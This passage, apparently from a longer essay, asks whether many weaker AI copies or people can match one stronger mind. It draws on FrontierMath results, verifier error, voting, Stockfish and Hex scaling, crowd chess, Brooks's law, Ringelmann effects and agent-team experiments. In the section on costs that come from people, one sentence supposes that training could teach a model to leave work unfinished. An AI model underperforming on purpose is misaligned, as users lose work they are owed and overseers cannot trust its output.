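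Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that by June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 87% on the easier tiers and 88% on the fourth. This is far above the 70% ceiling estimated eight months earlier for all models together, but the test had also changed after an audit found errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 123 corrections and five removals in the easier tiers. That total of 128 is close to the 125 private problems there that were unsolved in October 2025. Some of the faulty problems were probably among the solved ones, but a good part of the apparent ceiling may have come from errors in the test.

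The fourth tier gives firmer evidence of progress. The corrected version has 41 private problems, so Fable 5's score of 88% means it solved 36. The audit corrected only 12 problems in that tier, so at least 24 of the problems Fable 5 solved had needed no correction. Models had solved only 20 problems in the tier by the time of the GPT-5.4 runs, so at least four of those 24 were problems that no model had solved by then.

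This is decent evidence that newer models can do more within a practical number of attempts. It doesn't show that the older models had reached a ceiling, because none of these reports describes thousands of attempts by an older model at the newly solved problems. That experiment would be more useful than another new record. Such ceilings can be part of a behavioural test for a better mind.

### When the checking is unreliable

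So far we have assumed that a verifier picks out any right answer that appears. Proof checkers such as Lean come close to this, but most other verifiers make mistakes. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) examines what happens when a model keeps trying until a verifier accepts an answer, but the verifier sometimes accepts wrong ones, as code tests and AI judges do.

Suppose each attempt is right with chance p, and the verifier accepts every right answer and a fraction f of the wrong ones. Out of all attempts, a share p are right and accepted, and a share (1 − p)f are wrong and accepted. The first accepted answer is therefore right with chance p / (p + (1 − p)f). This chance doesn't depend on the number of attempts, so making more of them can't raise it.

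| Chance that one attempt is right | Chance that the accepted answer is right, if f is 1% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 10% | 92% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 9% |

With the same imperfect verifier, the highest success rate a weak model can reach is much lower than a strong one's. If the verifier were perfect, a worker who succeeds once in a thousand attempts would need about 700 attempts to match a mind that succeeds half the time. With a verifier that accepts one bad answer in a hundred, no number of attempts gets that worker above 9%. Running the same tests again doesn't help, because a bad answer that passes once will usually pass again, but adding a second verifier with different weaknesses would.

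Verifiers can also reject right answers. Usually this only slows the search, because another right answer may get through. But when the verifier rejects every right answer to a problem, as a wrong answer key does, more attempts don't help. Brown and colleagues found that one model solved all but one of 128 grade-school problems within 10,000 attempts, and the answer key to the remaining problem was wrong. For 35 of the 122 competition programming problems they checked, some solutions listed as correct failed the tests.

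Even an accurate answer key checks only the final answer. Epoch AI reported that the mathematician Ken Ono generally approved of GPT-5.2's solution to his FrontierMath problem but found its explanation somewhat lacking in rigour. Two other solutions were valid but used numerical shortcuts that the problems' author had not intended. Checking proofs would require a stricter verifier, and the pass@k for proofs could be lower.

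### Voting

When there is no verifier, the workers can vote. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed in 1785 how much this can help. If 101 voters choose between two answers and each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is right 98% of the time. That falls to 2% if each voter is right only 40% of the time. Adding voters makes the majority more likely to choose whichever answer each voter already tends to choose.

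With many possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes, but it still has to be the most common. This is much stricter than the requirement with a perfect verifier, where the right answer has to appear only once. Brown and colleagues measured the difference on competition-style mathematics problems. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the share of problems for which Llama-3-8B-Instruct had produced a right answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. Over the same range, when answers were chosen by majority vote, by another model's scores, or by a combination of the two, the largest improvement in the share of problems answered correctly was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

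Condorcet's result also requires the voters to make different mistakes. Copies of one model have the same training, so they are likely to share misconceptions. One FrontierMath author thought models got his problem wrong because they made a plausible assumption and never tried to prove it. A thousand copies that all make this assumption will outvote one that doesn't. If a model's copies share a misconception on a tenth of the problems and otherwise vote well, their majority will level off at 90% of problems correct as more copies vote, and a single better mind without the misconception can score higher.

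### Long chains of steps

Many tasks consist of steps that all have to go right, so a small difference in quality at each step becomes a large difference in results. The economist Michael Kremer based his 1993 O-ring model of production on such tasks, naming it after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In a chain of ten steps, a worker who gets each step right 90% of the time completes the whole chain only 35% of the time, while one who gets each step right 99% of the time completes it 90% of the time.

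A firm can sometimes replace one skilled worker with several less skilled ones if they can compare their work at each step, though Kremer assumed it can't. If three workers who are each right 90% of the time vote between two options at every step of a ten-step task, the majority is right 97.2% of the time, and the group gets all ten steps right 75% of the time.

A verifier at each step helps even more, as in Lorge and Solomon's second model. It treats a puzzle as a series of stages, and the group passes a stage if any member can, so one person can supply the first idea and another the second. If each of n workers has a chance pⱼ of passing stage j, the group's chance of solving the puzzle is the product of 1 − (1 − pⱼ)ⁿ over all the stages. Lorge and Solomon found that two stages could account for most of the extra success of Shaw's groups, but they had to guess how many students could do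 each stage and chose the guesses to fit the results.

For the ten-step problem in which a model gets each step right half the time, the same formula gives about 709 attempts for an even chance of success if a verifier can check only the finished solution. If the verifier can check every step, and all the workers continue from a correct one, four workers are enough for an even chance. Agents that exchange messages might gain in this way by passing on partial results, but only if they can tell which results are correct.

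*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) took this approach to an extreme. The task was the Tower of Hanoi, the puzzle of moving a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. A model that makes one mistake in a thousand moves would on average fail after about a thousand.

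The system used GPT-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model, and split the task into single moves. For each move, separate copies of the model received the current position and the previous move, then proposed the next move and the resulting position. The system kept sampling until one proposal led every other by three votes. It then passed the winning position to the copies responsible for the next move. It made all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

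The mathematics shows why such a small lead was enough. If each vote is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer is the first to lead by k votes with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ). With one mistake in a thousand votes and k = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, so a run of a million moves succeeds 99.9% of the time. With k = 2, it would succeed only about 35% of the time. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. Copies can vote on a move at the same time, but the moves have to happen in order, so extra copies improve accuracy but not speed.

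Shared errors were the main danger here too. Meyerson and colleagues discarded any reply that was too long or in the wrong format, because confused copies often produced such replies. This greatly reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. One move still took 18 rounds of voting. If the copies had favoured a wrong move at even one position out of a million, more votes would have made failure more likely.

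This is impressive evidence that many cheap workers can reliably carry out a very long task, and reasoning models would have cost more on this one. But every copy received the strategy for the puzzle in its instructions. Meyerson and colleagues did this to separate carrying out a plan from coming up with one. Shaw's students had to find the strategy themselves, and only two of the 21 who worked alone solved the three-disk version, which takes seven moves.

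A vote might also have supplied the idea, since the strategy in the instructions is the one that models suggest most often on their own. But the puzzle is famous, and its solution is in many books. On an open research problem, specialists have probably already tried the most common suggestion.

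## Trading thinking time and numbers for skill in board games

Board games measure skill more finely than most puzzles and test problems, which show only whether an answer is right. Ratings place players on a numerical scale, and a clock limits how long each player thinks. Games also give the clearest measure of how much extra time or how many helpers make up for less skill, because a tester can give the weaker side more of either until the two sides score equally.

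The usual scale for skill is the Elo rating, which Arpad Elo devised for chess. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 0.76. Over 100 games, that could mean 60 wins, 32 draws and 8 losses.

Only differences between ratings matter, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would change nothing. The rating system also assumes that skill is transitive (if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C). Jones (2021) points out in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* that this assumption fails completely in rock-paper-scissors. The assumption works much better in chess, but the size of a rating gap still depends on the conditions. *Useful data*, a collection of tests of the chess program Stockfish,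 includes one-minute games in which version 17 was 164 points ahead of version 14 with one set of opening positions and 72 ahead with another.

### What extra thinking time is worth

A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and replies, and more time lets it examine more positions. The Stockfish testers measured the benefit by matching the program against itself with unequal time. In their short games, each side normally has ten seconds for the whole game plus a tenth of a second per move. Giving one side eight times as much time raised its rating by about 393 points, or 131 for each doubling. In games six times as long, the same eightfold advantage added 218 rating points, or 73 for each doubling.

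Better versions of the program also gain less from extra time. Version 15 was over 600 points stronger than version 7, and in five-second games, 20% more time improved it by 25 points, compared with 38 for version 7.

Some of this decline comes from draws, which become more common as play improves. In the forum discussion *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, engine testers argued that the gain shrinks much less if draws are left out. The Stockfish results fit this. When Stockfish played with eight threads (calculations running side by side) against itself with one, the rating gain fell from 327 points in short games to 179 in longer ones. But the eight-thread version won 107 games for every loss in the short games and 159 in the longer ones. The second ratio is very rough because it is based on only three losses, but there is no sign that the advantage shrank. Chess may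 give a better player few chances to win against an opponent who rarely makes mistakes.

The thread tests also compare using more threads with using a faster one. Eight threads gained a little over 80% as many points as one thread given eight times as long, which makes them about as good as one thread running five and a half times as fast. In a later test, 64 threads had to examine about twice as many positions as one thread to play equally well, so they were about as good as one thread running 32 times as fast. This is a very good rate for a group, helped by a shared memory of examined positions that prevents much repeated work, and by the fact that the threads need no explanations from one another.

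### What better judgement is worth

A program can also improve by judging positions better. Until 2020, Stockfish judged them with a formula experts had written by hand. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, replacing the formula with a small neural network gained 93 points in ten-second games with equal time. The chess site Lichess found that Stockfish could examine about 2.25 million positions with the network in the time it took to examine 4 million with the formula. Stockfish therefore played better while examining little more than half as many positions.

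At 131 points per doubling of thinking time, a gain of 93 points equals the effect of thinking for about 1.6 times as long. When both sides had twice the time and eight threads each, the gain was still 89 points, and the ratio of wins to losses rose from 2.8 to 4.8.

The network learned to judge positions from Stockfish's evaluations of millions of them, each based on a moderately deep search. The time Stockfish had spent searching improved the network's later judgement, which is a small example of Bostrom's indirect reach.

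Comparing versions 14 and 17 shows more directly how much extra thinking time can make up for less skill. To match version 17, version 14 needs about six times as much thinking time in ten-second games and about 16 times as much in one-minute games. The second figure is an extrapolation, because version 17 was still ahead when version 14 had eight times as long. If extra threads help version 14 as much as they did in the earlier tests, about nine threads could match one thread of version 17 in the short games and about 30 could match it in the longer ones.

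Both rates are low enough to meet easily, which fits the numbers view. But the rate rises when both sides have longer to think, so the better program makes better use of the extra time. Someone who tested only ten-second games would underestimate how many workers are needed in longer games.

### Training against search in Hex

Jones studied a similar trade in Hex. Two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Every game has a winner, so draws can't hide differences in skill. A program called MoHex can play perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9, so the highest possible skill on those boards is known.

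The players were versions of AlphaZero, a method that combines a neural network with a search. The network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the search uses both to explore what might happen next. Since the search chooses better moves than the network alone, the network can learn from games that the combined system plays against itself. Jones trained about 200 agents of different sizes, saved copies at various stages, and had the copies play one another.

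Between random and perfect play, the best agents gained about 500 rating points for each tenfold increase in training computation. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes similar results for Connect Four and Pentago. The computation needed for perfect play rose about sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and one column, or more than 100,000-fold from a 3 × 3 board to a 9 × 9 one.

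Jones then varied how much the agents searched during play on the 9 × 9 board. An agent with ten times as much training could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search. So an agent that had to examine 225 positions per move would need only 15 after ten times the training, and one after a hundred times. More training can't reduce the search any further, because an agent that examines a single position is already relying on the network's output alone.

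Each agent's rating rose with more search and then levelled off, though Jones only tested searches of up to 512 positions per move. This levelling off doesn't prove that a poorly trained agent has an absolute ceiling, because an unlimited search would eventually solve a board of this size.

Jones had expected improving play through search to take much less compute than improving it through training, because a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across all of them. He was surprised that the two traded off so evenly. Training also has to happen only once, while the agent has to search again on every move.

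A Hex agent with twice as much training computation as its opponent won about two thirds of the time. Jones compared this with a game in which each player draws one random number per unit of computation and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws would also win two thirds of the time. If Hex worked like this, a better player would be equivalent to a larger crowd of guessers, consistent with the numbers view. But the random-number game would give 400 rating points for each tenfold increase in draws, and the Hex agents gained somewhat more for each tenfold increase in computation. Jones said the resemblance might be a coincidence.

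He also looked for sudden jumps in performance, which might have meant that an agent had discovered a key insight, and found none. Hex has very simple rules, so other games might still have such jumps.

### Crowds against a champion

The best-known test of a human crowd is the game Yudkowsky cited, Kasparov against the World. It began in June 1999, and more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. The World played whichever move got the most votes. Kasparov had 12 hours for each move. The World's advisers then had 12 hours to write recommendations, and the voters had 18 more to discuss them and choose. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months.

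Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten a crowd of voters in 1996, so the organizers had reason to doubt that voting alone would be enough, and they recruited four strong young players to recommend moves. One of them, the 15-year-old US women's champion Irina Krush, kept a shared record of everyone's suggestions and the objections to them. The World chose her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th. Russian grandmasters sent her ideas, and other participants analysed positions with chess programs. Kasparov also sometimes consulted two other players, and he read the World's public discussions.

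The World lost because of a mistake in judgement, although Yudkowsky blamed the slowness of human communication. Later computer analysis showed that the World could still have drawn at move 54, but it played a losing move that Krush and others in the forum had recommended. Another official adviser had suggested a move that would have held the draw, and better communication might have helped the World find it. Four moves later, Krush's recommendation arrived late because of an email mix-up and the World chose a different move, but by then both moves lost.

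In 2025, the world's top-ranked player, Magnus Carlsen, played a similar game on the website Chess.com. The World again played the move with the most votes, after 24 hours of voting. The pieces on the back row started in a semi-random order, so neither side could rely on memorized openings. Chess.com predicted in *Announcing* that Carlsen would "almost definitely" win, but KUNR (2025) reported that some 143,000 opponents held him to a draw over six and a half weeks.

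Far fewer than 143,000 people voted on each move. TarjeiJS, in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*, counted 508,000 votes in all, or about 16,000 for each of the 32 moves. On the fifth move, 35% of voters chose a blunder that would have lost a piece, and the blunder fell 700 votes short of being played. Carlsen said that after the opening the World didn't give him "a single chance".

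Neither game reliably shows how many ordinary players it takes to match a champion. The 2025 crowd had five coaches, including a grandmaster, and *Announcing Your Coaches For Magnus Carlsen Vs. The World* promised regular analysis in the style of the 1999 match. Voters could also have consulted a phone program that plays better than Carlsen. They had a day per move, which was plenty of time to do so and to find mistakes they would have missed in an ordinary game.

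Each match was also only one game. By the Elo formula, a player rated 400 points below an opponent has an expected score of 0.09, which is what they would get by drawing 18% of their games and losing the rest. So a single draw isn't strong evidence of equal skill. A better experiment would have amateurs with known ratings play many games in crowds of different sizes, at a few minutes per move and without coaches or programs.

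### Programs that vote

In *A System-Design Outline of the Distributed-Shogi-System Akara 2010*, Hoki, Yokoyama and colleagues combined four programs that played shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Each program had four seconds to choose a move, and the system played the move with the most votes. It won 73% of 1,000 games against Gekisashi, one of the four. Bonanza, the best program on its own, won 62% against Gekisashi. The other two won 36% and 37%, but the system did better than Bonanza even with their votes included.

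The vote gained about 88 rating points over Bonanza but used four times the computation. A fair comparison would give Bonanza 16 seconds per move. Stockfish gains about 150 points from four times as much thinking time, even in the one-minute games, so running a single program for longer may be a better use of the same computers. The advantage of voting is that all the programs can think at once, which matters when time is limited.

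The four programs had different developers and made different mistakes, so when only one of them chose a bad move, the others could outvote it. Combining copies of one program helps less. In an experiment with the chess program Crafty, each copy had small random changes to its evaluation of positions, and the system took the move from the copy with the highest evaluation. The share of correct answers on 2,180 chess problems rose only from 55.6% to 57.1%.

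Computers can also split a single search. Eight computers running another of the shogi programs this way beat one computer more than 70% of the time. Akara, the full system, combined voting with split search, and in October 2010 it became the first program to beat a professional shogi player in a public game. But about 200 of its computers had little influence on the moves, because the developers hadn't been able to test them fully and so gave their votes little weight.

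### Exponential costs on a logarithmic chart

Researchers often plot skill against the logarithm of computation, where each step along the horizontal axis multiplies the computation by the same factor. The philosopher Toby Ord warned in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) that a straight line on such a chart looks like steady progress even though the computation required grows exponentially. If each doubling of thinking time adds 73 rating points, for example, ten doublings add 730 points but multiply the thinking time by 1,024.

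Ord's main example was o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI announced in December 2024. It scored much higher than its predecessor, o1, on a set of visual puzzles, but its most expensive setting used more than 1,000 times as much computation as o1's cheapest. That setting cost about $3,000 per puzzle, while an untrained person could solve one for $3. The chart of these results never showed the two models at the same cost, so readers couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from a better model and how much from more thinking. Brown and colleagues' repeated attempts also produce fairly straight lines on this kind of chart, so a straight line is consistent with brute force. Ord guessed, though, that o1 was doing better than that.

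Ord suggested looking at the whole curve. If a new system's curve has the same shape but lies further left, the system needs fewer resources for the same performance, by a constant factor. A steeper curve or a higher plateau is more impressive. Ord's example of a steeper curve is alpha-beta pruning, a method that stops examining a move once it finds a reply that makes the move worse than one already found. With 30 possible moves per turn, looking six turns ahead means considering 729 million sequences. At its best, pruning reduces this to about 54,000, and the saving grows with every further turn.

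By this standard, Stockfish 17 does more than reach version 14's skill in less time. To match it, version 14 needs about six times as much thinking time in short games and about 16 times as much in long ones. The multiple would be the same in both if version 17's curve had only moved to the left. Brown and colleagues found something closer to a constant multiple when they compared language models from the same family.

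Whether the computation needed grows exponentially with skill also depends on how one measures skill, because Elo is a logarithmic scale. By Jones's figures, ten times the training adds 500 Elo points, which multiplies a player's odds of winning by about 18. The computation rises exponentially with rating points, but the odds of winning rise faster than the computation, which may make the extra training worthwhile for someone who only wants to beat a particular opponent.

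### What games leave out

A chess player chooses from a few dozen legal moves, and the rules determine who has won. In most other work, someone has to decide what to attempt, and people may disagree for years about whether the result was any good. Testers can play 60,000 games to measure a small difference between two programs, but nobody can have 60,000 teams write the same operating system and score the results on one scale. The shogi programs could also vote because the rules defined every possible move, whereas a research group can't vote for an idea that none of its members has had.

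## Brooks's law and the cost of coordinating people

Voters in a chess match can each study the board alone, but people who build something together have to make their parts fit. IBM learned how hard this can be when it wrote OS/360, an operating system meant to run on every model of the System/360 computers it announced in April 1964. The Computer History Museum describes OS/360 as hard to write and late, and IBM had to make three special systems for its smallest machines.

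Fred Brooks managed the development of OS/360, which took about 5,000 person-years between 1963 and 1966. At the peak, over 1,000 people worked on it, including writers, clerks and secretaries as well as programmers. When the project fell behind, Brooks added programmers, and he later concluded that this had delayed it further. He stated the lesson in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) as Brooks's law: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later."

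Managers often measure a job in person-months, which treats twelve people working for one month as equivalent to one person working for a year. Brooks pointed out that these cost the same, but they get the same amount done only when workers can divide the job without talking to one another, as in reaping wheat.

Brooks gave three reasons why software is different. New workers need training, which takes effort in proportion to their number. Workers whose work has to fit together must also talk to each other, and n workers form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 4 workers have 6 pairs and 50 have 1,225. Finally, some tasks can't be divided at all, just as a pregnancy takes nine months no matter how many women are assigned to it. Brooks thought many software tasks were like this because debugging has to proceed in order.

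### Adding people to a late project

Brooks illustrated the law with a job that three people should finish in four months, or 12 person-months of work. The first quarter takes them two months instead of one. If the rest of the estimate was right, nine person-months of work remain and two months are left, so the manager needs four and a half people and hires two more. One of the original three then spends a month training them while the other two do two person-months of work, which leaves seven person-months for five people to do in the last month.

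The five will miss the deadline, and Brooks thought they would finish as late as if nobody had joined. Training alone wouldn't delay them that much. Five people can do the remaining seven person-months of work in 1.4 months, so they would finish after about 4.4 months, while the original three would need five. The larger team would also need five months only if dividing up the work again and testing it for longer added another three person-months. Brooks expected this extra work to be substantial but didn't estimate it.

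Brooks said he was "oversimplifying outrageously" when he introduced his law, and later studies suggest that he was. In the 1995 edition of his book, he discussed a simulation by Tarek Abdel-Hamid and Stuart Madnick, in which newcomers learn gradually and take up their colleagues' time. In the simulation, adding people to a late project always made it more expensive but didn't always make it later. Newcomers slowed the work at first and took weeks to make up for it, so adding them early was much safer. Stutzke tested a simpler model against a real project that doubled its staff after a delay and still finished on the original schedule. Neither model included the time needed to divide up the work again, so both may underestimate the delay caused by adding people. Brooks kept the law as a rule of thumb.

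### How large a team can usefully get

A team that is large from the start doesn't have to train people who join late, but its members still have to talk to each other. Suppose each person works 40 hours a week and spends half an hour of that talking with each colleague. A team of n people then has n × (40 − (n − 1)/2) hours a week left for other work.

| People | Hours of work per week |
|---|---|
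| 1 | 40 |
| 10 | 355 |
| 20 | 610 |
| 40 | 820 |
| 60 | 630 |
| 80 | 40 |

The total peaks at 820 hours with 40 or 41 people, about what 20 people could do if they never had to meet. After that, each added person takes up more time than they contribute, and a team of 81 has no time left for work.

One person who worked 21 times as fast as these people would do the equivalent of 840 hours of their work a week, which is more than a team of any size could do if it met like this. The meetings alone would make the exchange rate infinite, even if the parts of the task could be done in any order.

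Better organization can raise the limit. If the 40 people split into five groups of eight and only the five leaders meet across groups, meetings take up 150 hours a week instead of 780, which leaves 1,450 hours for work. But this is possible only if each group can build its part without knowing much about the others. On OS/360, every programmer had a copy of all the project's documents, over 10,000 pages. The computer scientist David Parnas argued that programmers should see only how to connect to one another's parts, not what is inside them. Brooks called this a "recipe for disaster" in 1975 but admitted in 1995 that Parnas had been right.

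Brooks also considered using fewer and better people. In one study, the best of a group of experienced programmers were about ten times as productive as the worst. He imagined a team of ten people, each seven times as productive as a mediocre programmer, and assumed a further sevenfold gain because a small team spends less time communicating. Each would then do the work of 49 people in a large organization, and the ten could write OS/360 in about ten years. Only one of the two factors of seven comes from ability, so much of the 49-fold advantage reflects how inefficiently large teams work. Brooks deliberately chose generous factors, but ten years was still too long, so IBM needed a large workforce to finish the product while people still wanted it.

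### Work that has to happen in order

Gene Amdahl, who designed the original System/360 architecture, described a related limit for computers in 1967. Let s be the share of a job's time that one worker spends on steps that nobody can share. If n workers divide the rest perfectly, they finish the job faster than one worker by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/n).

If s is 10%, ten workers finish about 5.3 times as fast as one, 100 workers finish 9.2 times as fast, and no number of workers can finish ten times as fast. The time for clerks to run a model by hand, W/n + D, follows the same law.

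Under Amdahl's law, extra workers shorten only the part of a job that they can share. A worker who thinks 20 times as fast and never has to wait also shortens the part that has to happen in order, and so finishes the whole job 20 times as fast. If a tenth of a job has to happen in order, extra workers can speed the job up by at most 10 times, so a system that finishes the job 20 times as fast as an ordinary worker must have some advantage besides number. That advantage may be speed, but a better mind might also find a method with fewer steps.

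Amdahl's law assumes a job of fixed size. John Gustafson argued in 1988 that people with more computers usually take on larger problems, in which the steps that must be done in sequence may matter less. If 100 workers are all busy for 90% of a project's duration and only one is busy for the rest, together they do about 90 times as much as one worker would in the same time.

Software projects seem to follow both patterns. Brooks's 1995 edition describes Barry Boehm's study of 63 projects, mostly in aerospace. Boehm found that the cheapest schedule, in months, was about 2.5 times the cube root of the person-months required. A project of 1,000 person-months should take 25 months, with an average of 40 people. A project eight times as large should take only twice as long, with an average of 160 people. But hardly any project finished in less than three quarters of the calculated time, however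 many people worked on it.

### What groups lose in practice

The psychologist Ivan Steiner used the term "process loss" for the gap between what a group could achieve and what it does achieve. A group's potential depends on the type of task. In an additive task, such as pulling a rope, this is the sum of the members' efforts. In a disjunctive task, such as Shaw's puzzles, it depends on the best member, and in a conjunctive task, such as climbing a mountain roped together, it depends on the weakest.

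Extra members help with additive and disjunctive tasks but can make conjunctive ones harder, because each new member adds another part that can go wrong, like an extra step in one of Kremer's chains.

The best-known measurements of process loss come from Maximilien Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer who collected them in the 1880s. *Ringelmann rediscovered* (Kravitz and Martin, 1986) reports that he was mainly comparing different ways for people to push or pull a load, and that he attributed the groups' losses to poor coordination, though he knew that motivation could matter. *Many Hands Make Light the Work* (Latané, Williams and Harkins, 1979) gives his results. Pairs pulled with 93% of their combined individual strength, groups of three with 85%, and groups of eight with 49%, so eight people together pulled about as hard as four pulling separately.

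Steiner noticed that the total loss was proportional to the number of pairs, as in Brooks's account of communication. Each pair reduced the group's pull by about 15% of one person's pull. By that formula, seven people would have pulled as hard as eight.

Ingham, Levinger and colleagues (1974) found a different pattern in a more careful experiment, reported in *The Ringelmann Effect*. They gave students footrests and measured their pull electronically. Groups of three pulled at 82% of their potential, but groups of six still pulled at 78%. In a second experiment, blindfolded students pulled alone while assistants behind them pretended to pull. Students who thought they had five partners pulled at 86% of their usual strength. Because nobody else was pulling, they must have been trying less hard rather than coordinating badly.

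Latané and colleagues found larger losses when they asked students to shout. Groups of six made 36% as much noise as the sum of their members' individual shouts. Students who shouted alone, but believed that five others were shouting too, made 74% as much noise as when they believed they were shouting alone. The researchers attributed about half of the groups' loss to reduced effort and half to poor coordination, which includes sound waves cancelling out. They suggested, among other explanations, that people make less effort when nobody can tell who did what, because they get only a fraction of the credit for their own work.

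In the shouting experiment, effort per person fell roughly as n^(−0.14), where n was the number of people the students believed were shouting. If the same were true of larger groups, their total effort would grow as n^0.86. About 15 people would then match ten working at full effort, and about 210 would match 100. Reduced effort of this kind raises the number of people needed, but it doesn't cap their total effort.

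### Output per person in software teams

Pulling ropes is very different from writing software, and researchers disagree about how team size affects software work. To find out why they disagree, Gote and Mavrodiev assembled a very large collection of projects from GitHub, a website where programmers share code, for *Big Data = Big Insights?* (2022). According to *Oops!... I did it again* (2025), they found that output per person fell as teams grew, on several measures of productivity. This finding is weaker than Brooks's law, because a team's total output can keep rising while output per person falls.

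*Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016) argues that output in open-source software grows faster than the number of contributors. A rival study had found diminishing returns in 58 popular projects, each with more than 50 active developers. The evidence for faster growth came from 164 projects picked at random, most of which were presumably smaller. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) reviews another study that found faster-than-proportional growth among GitHub projects with fewer than 20 contributors. Perhaps sharing knowledge helps small teams more than the time spent talking slows them, but this stops being true in large teams.

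It is also hard to decide who belongs to an open-source team. A small core may write up to 90% of the code, while many others contribute once and leave. Suppose five people make 100 changes each and 45 more people make one change each. The average falls from 100 changes per person to about 11, although nobody has slowed down. Larger teams can also appear to cause faster progress, because a project that is already progressing quickly may attract more contributors. These studies observed existing projects and didn't assign people to teams at random, so they are weak evidence about how an extra programmer would affect a project.

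In the 2024 review, projects were more productive when a few developers did most of the work and the others helped occasionally. Brooks had recommended a similar arrangement, proposed by Harlan Mills, in which one chief programmer designs and writes the program. A deputy, an editor, a toolmaker and several others support that person, much as a surgical team supports a surgeon. The extra workers save the best programmer's time without adding designs of their own.

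### Costs that come from people and costs that come from the task

Some of these problems exist because the workers are people. Every copy of an AI model starts with everything the model learned in training, while an experienced programmer's knowledge can't be copied into a newcomer's head. A new copy still needs information about the project, but a developer can give it the same notes as the other copies. A model can read in seconds the roughly 4,500 words that a person speaks in half an hour. Copies also have no wages or credit to divide, so they lack some of the reasons people have for making less effort, although training could teach a model to leave work unfinished.

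Other costs come from the task. If one step needs the result of another, any worker has to wait for it. If two parts have to fit together, their builders need a shared design, and a change to one part may require a change to the other. Copies of an AI can't avoid these costs, but they might avoid the others. Experiments with teams of AI agents can show how many they avoid in practice.

The time workers spend talking in pairs depends on the task and its design, which determine how many pairs need to talk, and on the workers, who determine how long each conversation takes. If the half-hour meetings lasted one minute, the best team size would rise from about 40 to 1,200, and the team's output from 820 hours a week to about 24,000. There would still be a limit to the team's useful size as long as every worker had to consult every other.

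## Experiments with teams of AI agents

Copies of one AI model start with the same knowledge and think equally well and equally fast, so adding copies changes only the number of workers. This makes them better subjects than people for testing the effect of that number alone.

An agent team usually consists of several copies of a language model that send one another text. In many teams, one copy is the orchestrator, which splits up the task, gives the parts to sub-agents and combines their results. A sub-agent may have its own tools, such as web search, but the orchestrator's message is often its only information about the task. In other teams, there is no orchestrator, and the agents answer separately, read one another's answers and revise their own. Researchers call this debate.

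### Equal budgets

Five agents that debate for three rounds call their model 15 times. If they do better than a single call, the discussion may have helped, or the extra computing may explain the whole improvement, since one agent could also have used it to think for longer or make several attempts. A fair test therefore gives both sides the same amount of computing.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, worked out how many separate attempts cost as much as a debate. Suppose K agents debate for T rounds, and in every round after the first each agent also reads the other agents' latest answers. If r is the share of an attempt's tokens that the model writes rather than reads, the debate uses as many tokens as

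KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

separate attempts. With five agents, three rounds and r at one half, that comes to 35. The fair opponent for this team is a vote among 35 separate answers, and many studies have used a single answer instead.

Whether debate among agents appears to help or hurt accuracy can depend on what it is compared with. In experiments by Choi and colleagues that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average, and a debate among five agents reached 71.5%. But a vote on the answers the five agents gave before reading each other's reached 74.7%.

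*PACE* gathers such comparisons from nine studies. In 360 of them, teams were compared with a single model that made several attempts without any communication. The teams scored 5.1 percentage points lower on average and led in about 24% of the comparisons, but these studies didn't ensure that both sides used equal computing. In another 114 comparisons, from two studies that limited both sides to the same amount of some resource, the teams trailed by 1.2 points and led in 37 (about 32%).

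The averages are a rough guide at best, because six of the nine studies were sceptical audits of claims about teams and one study supplied 140 of the 360 comparisons. Still, the averages are a good reason to distrust any report of a team's success in which the team's opponent had only one attempt.

### Divisible and serial tasks

Teams do much better on some tasks than on others. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six tests. One kind had an orchestrator, one debated, and one combined the two. In the fourth, the agents worked independently and the system joined their outputs together. The study covered nine models, from small ones such as GPT-5-nano up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which made 260 combinations of model, arrangement and test. Each team shared the maximum number of steps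 that the single agent had to itself. Because the limit applied to steps rather than tokens, the amount of computation was only roughly equal.

| Test | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | about 55% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | about 21% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | about 56% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | 17.0% |

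Financial analysis divides well among agents. A single agent searched for news of a merger, then for company filings, and moved between sources without exploring any of them in depth. Sub-agents could explore different sources at the same time, and the team with an orchestrator scored 81% higher than the single agent.

The planning test asks an agent to make objects in the video game Minecraft, which is a serial task. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put six blocks in place and crafted the wall. A team with an orchestrator assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. Only the third agent did work the task required, while the other two used up steps and messages.

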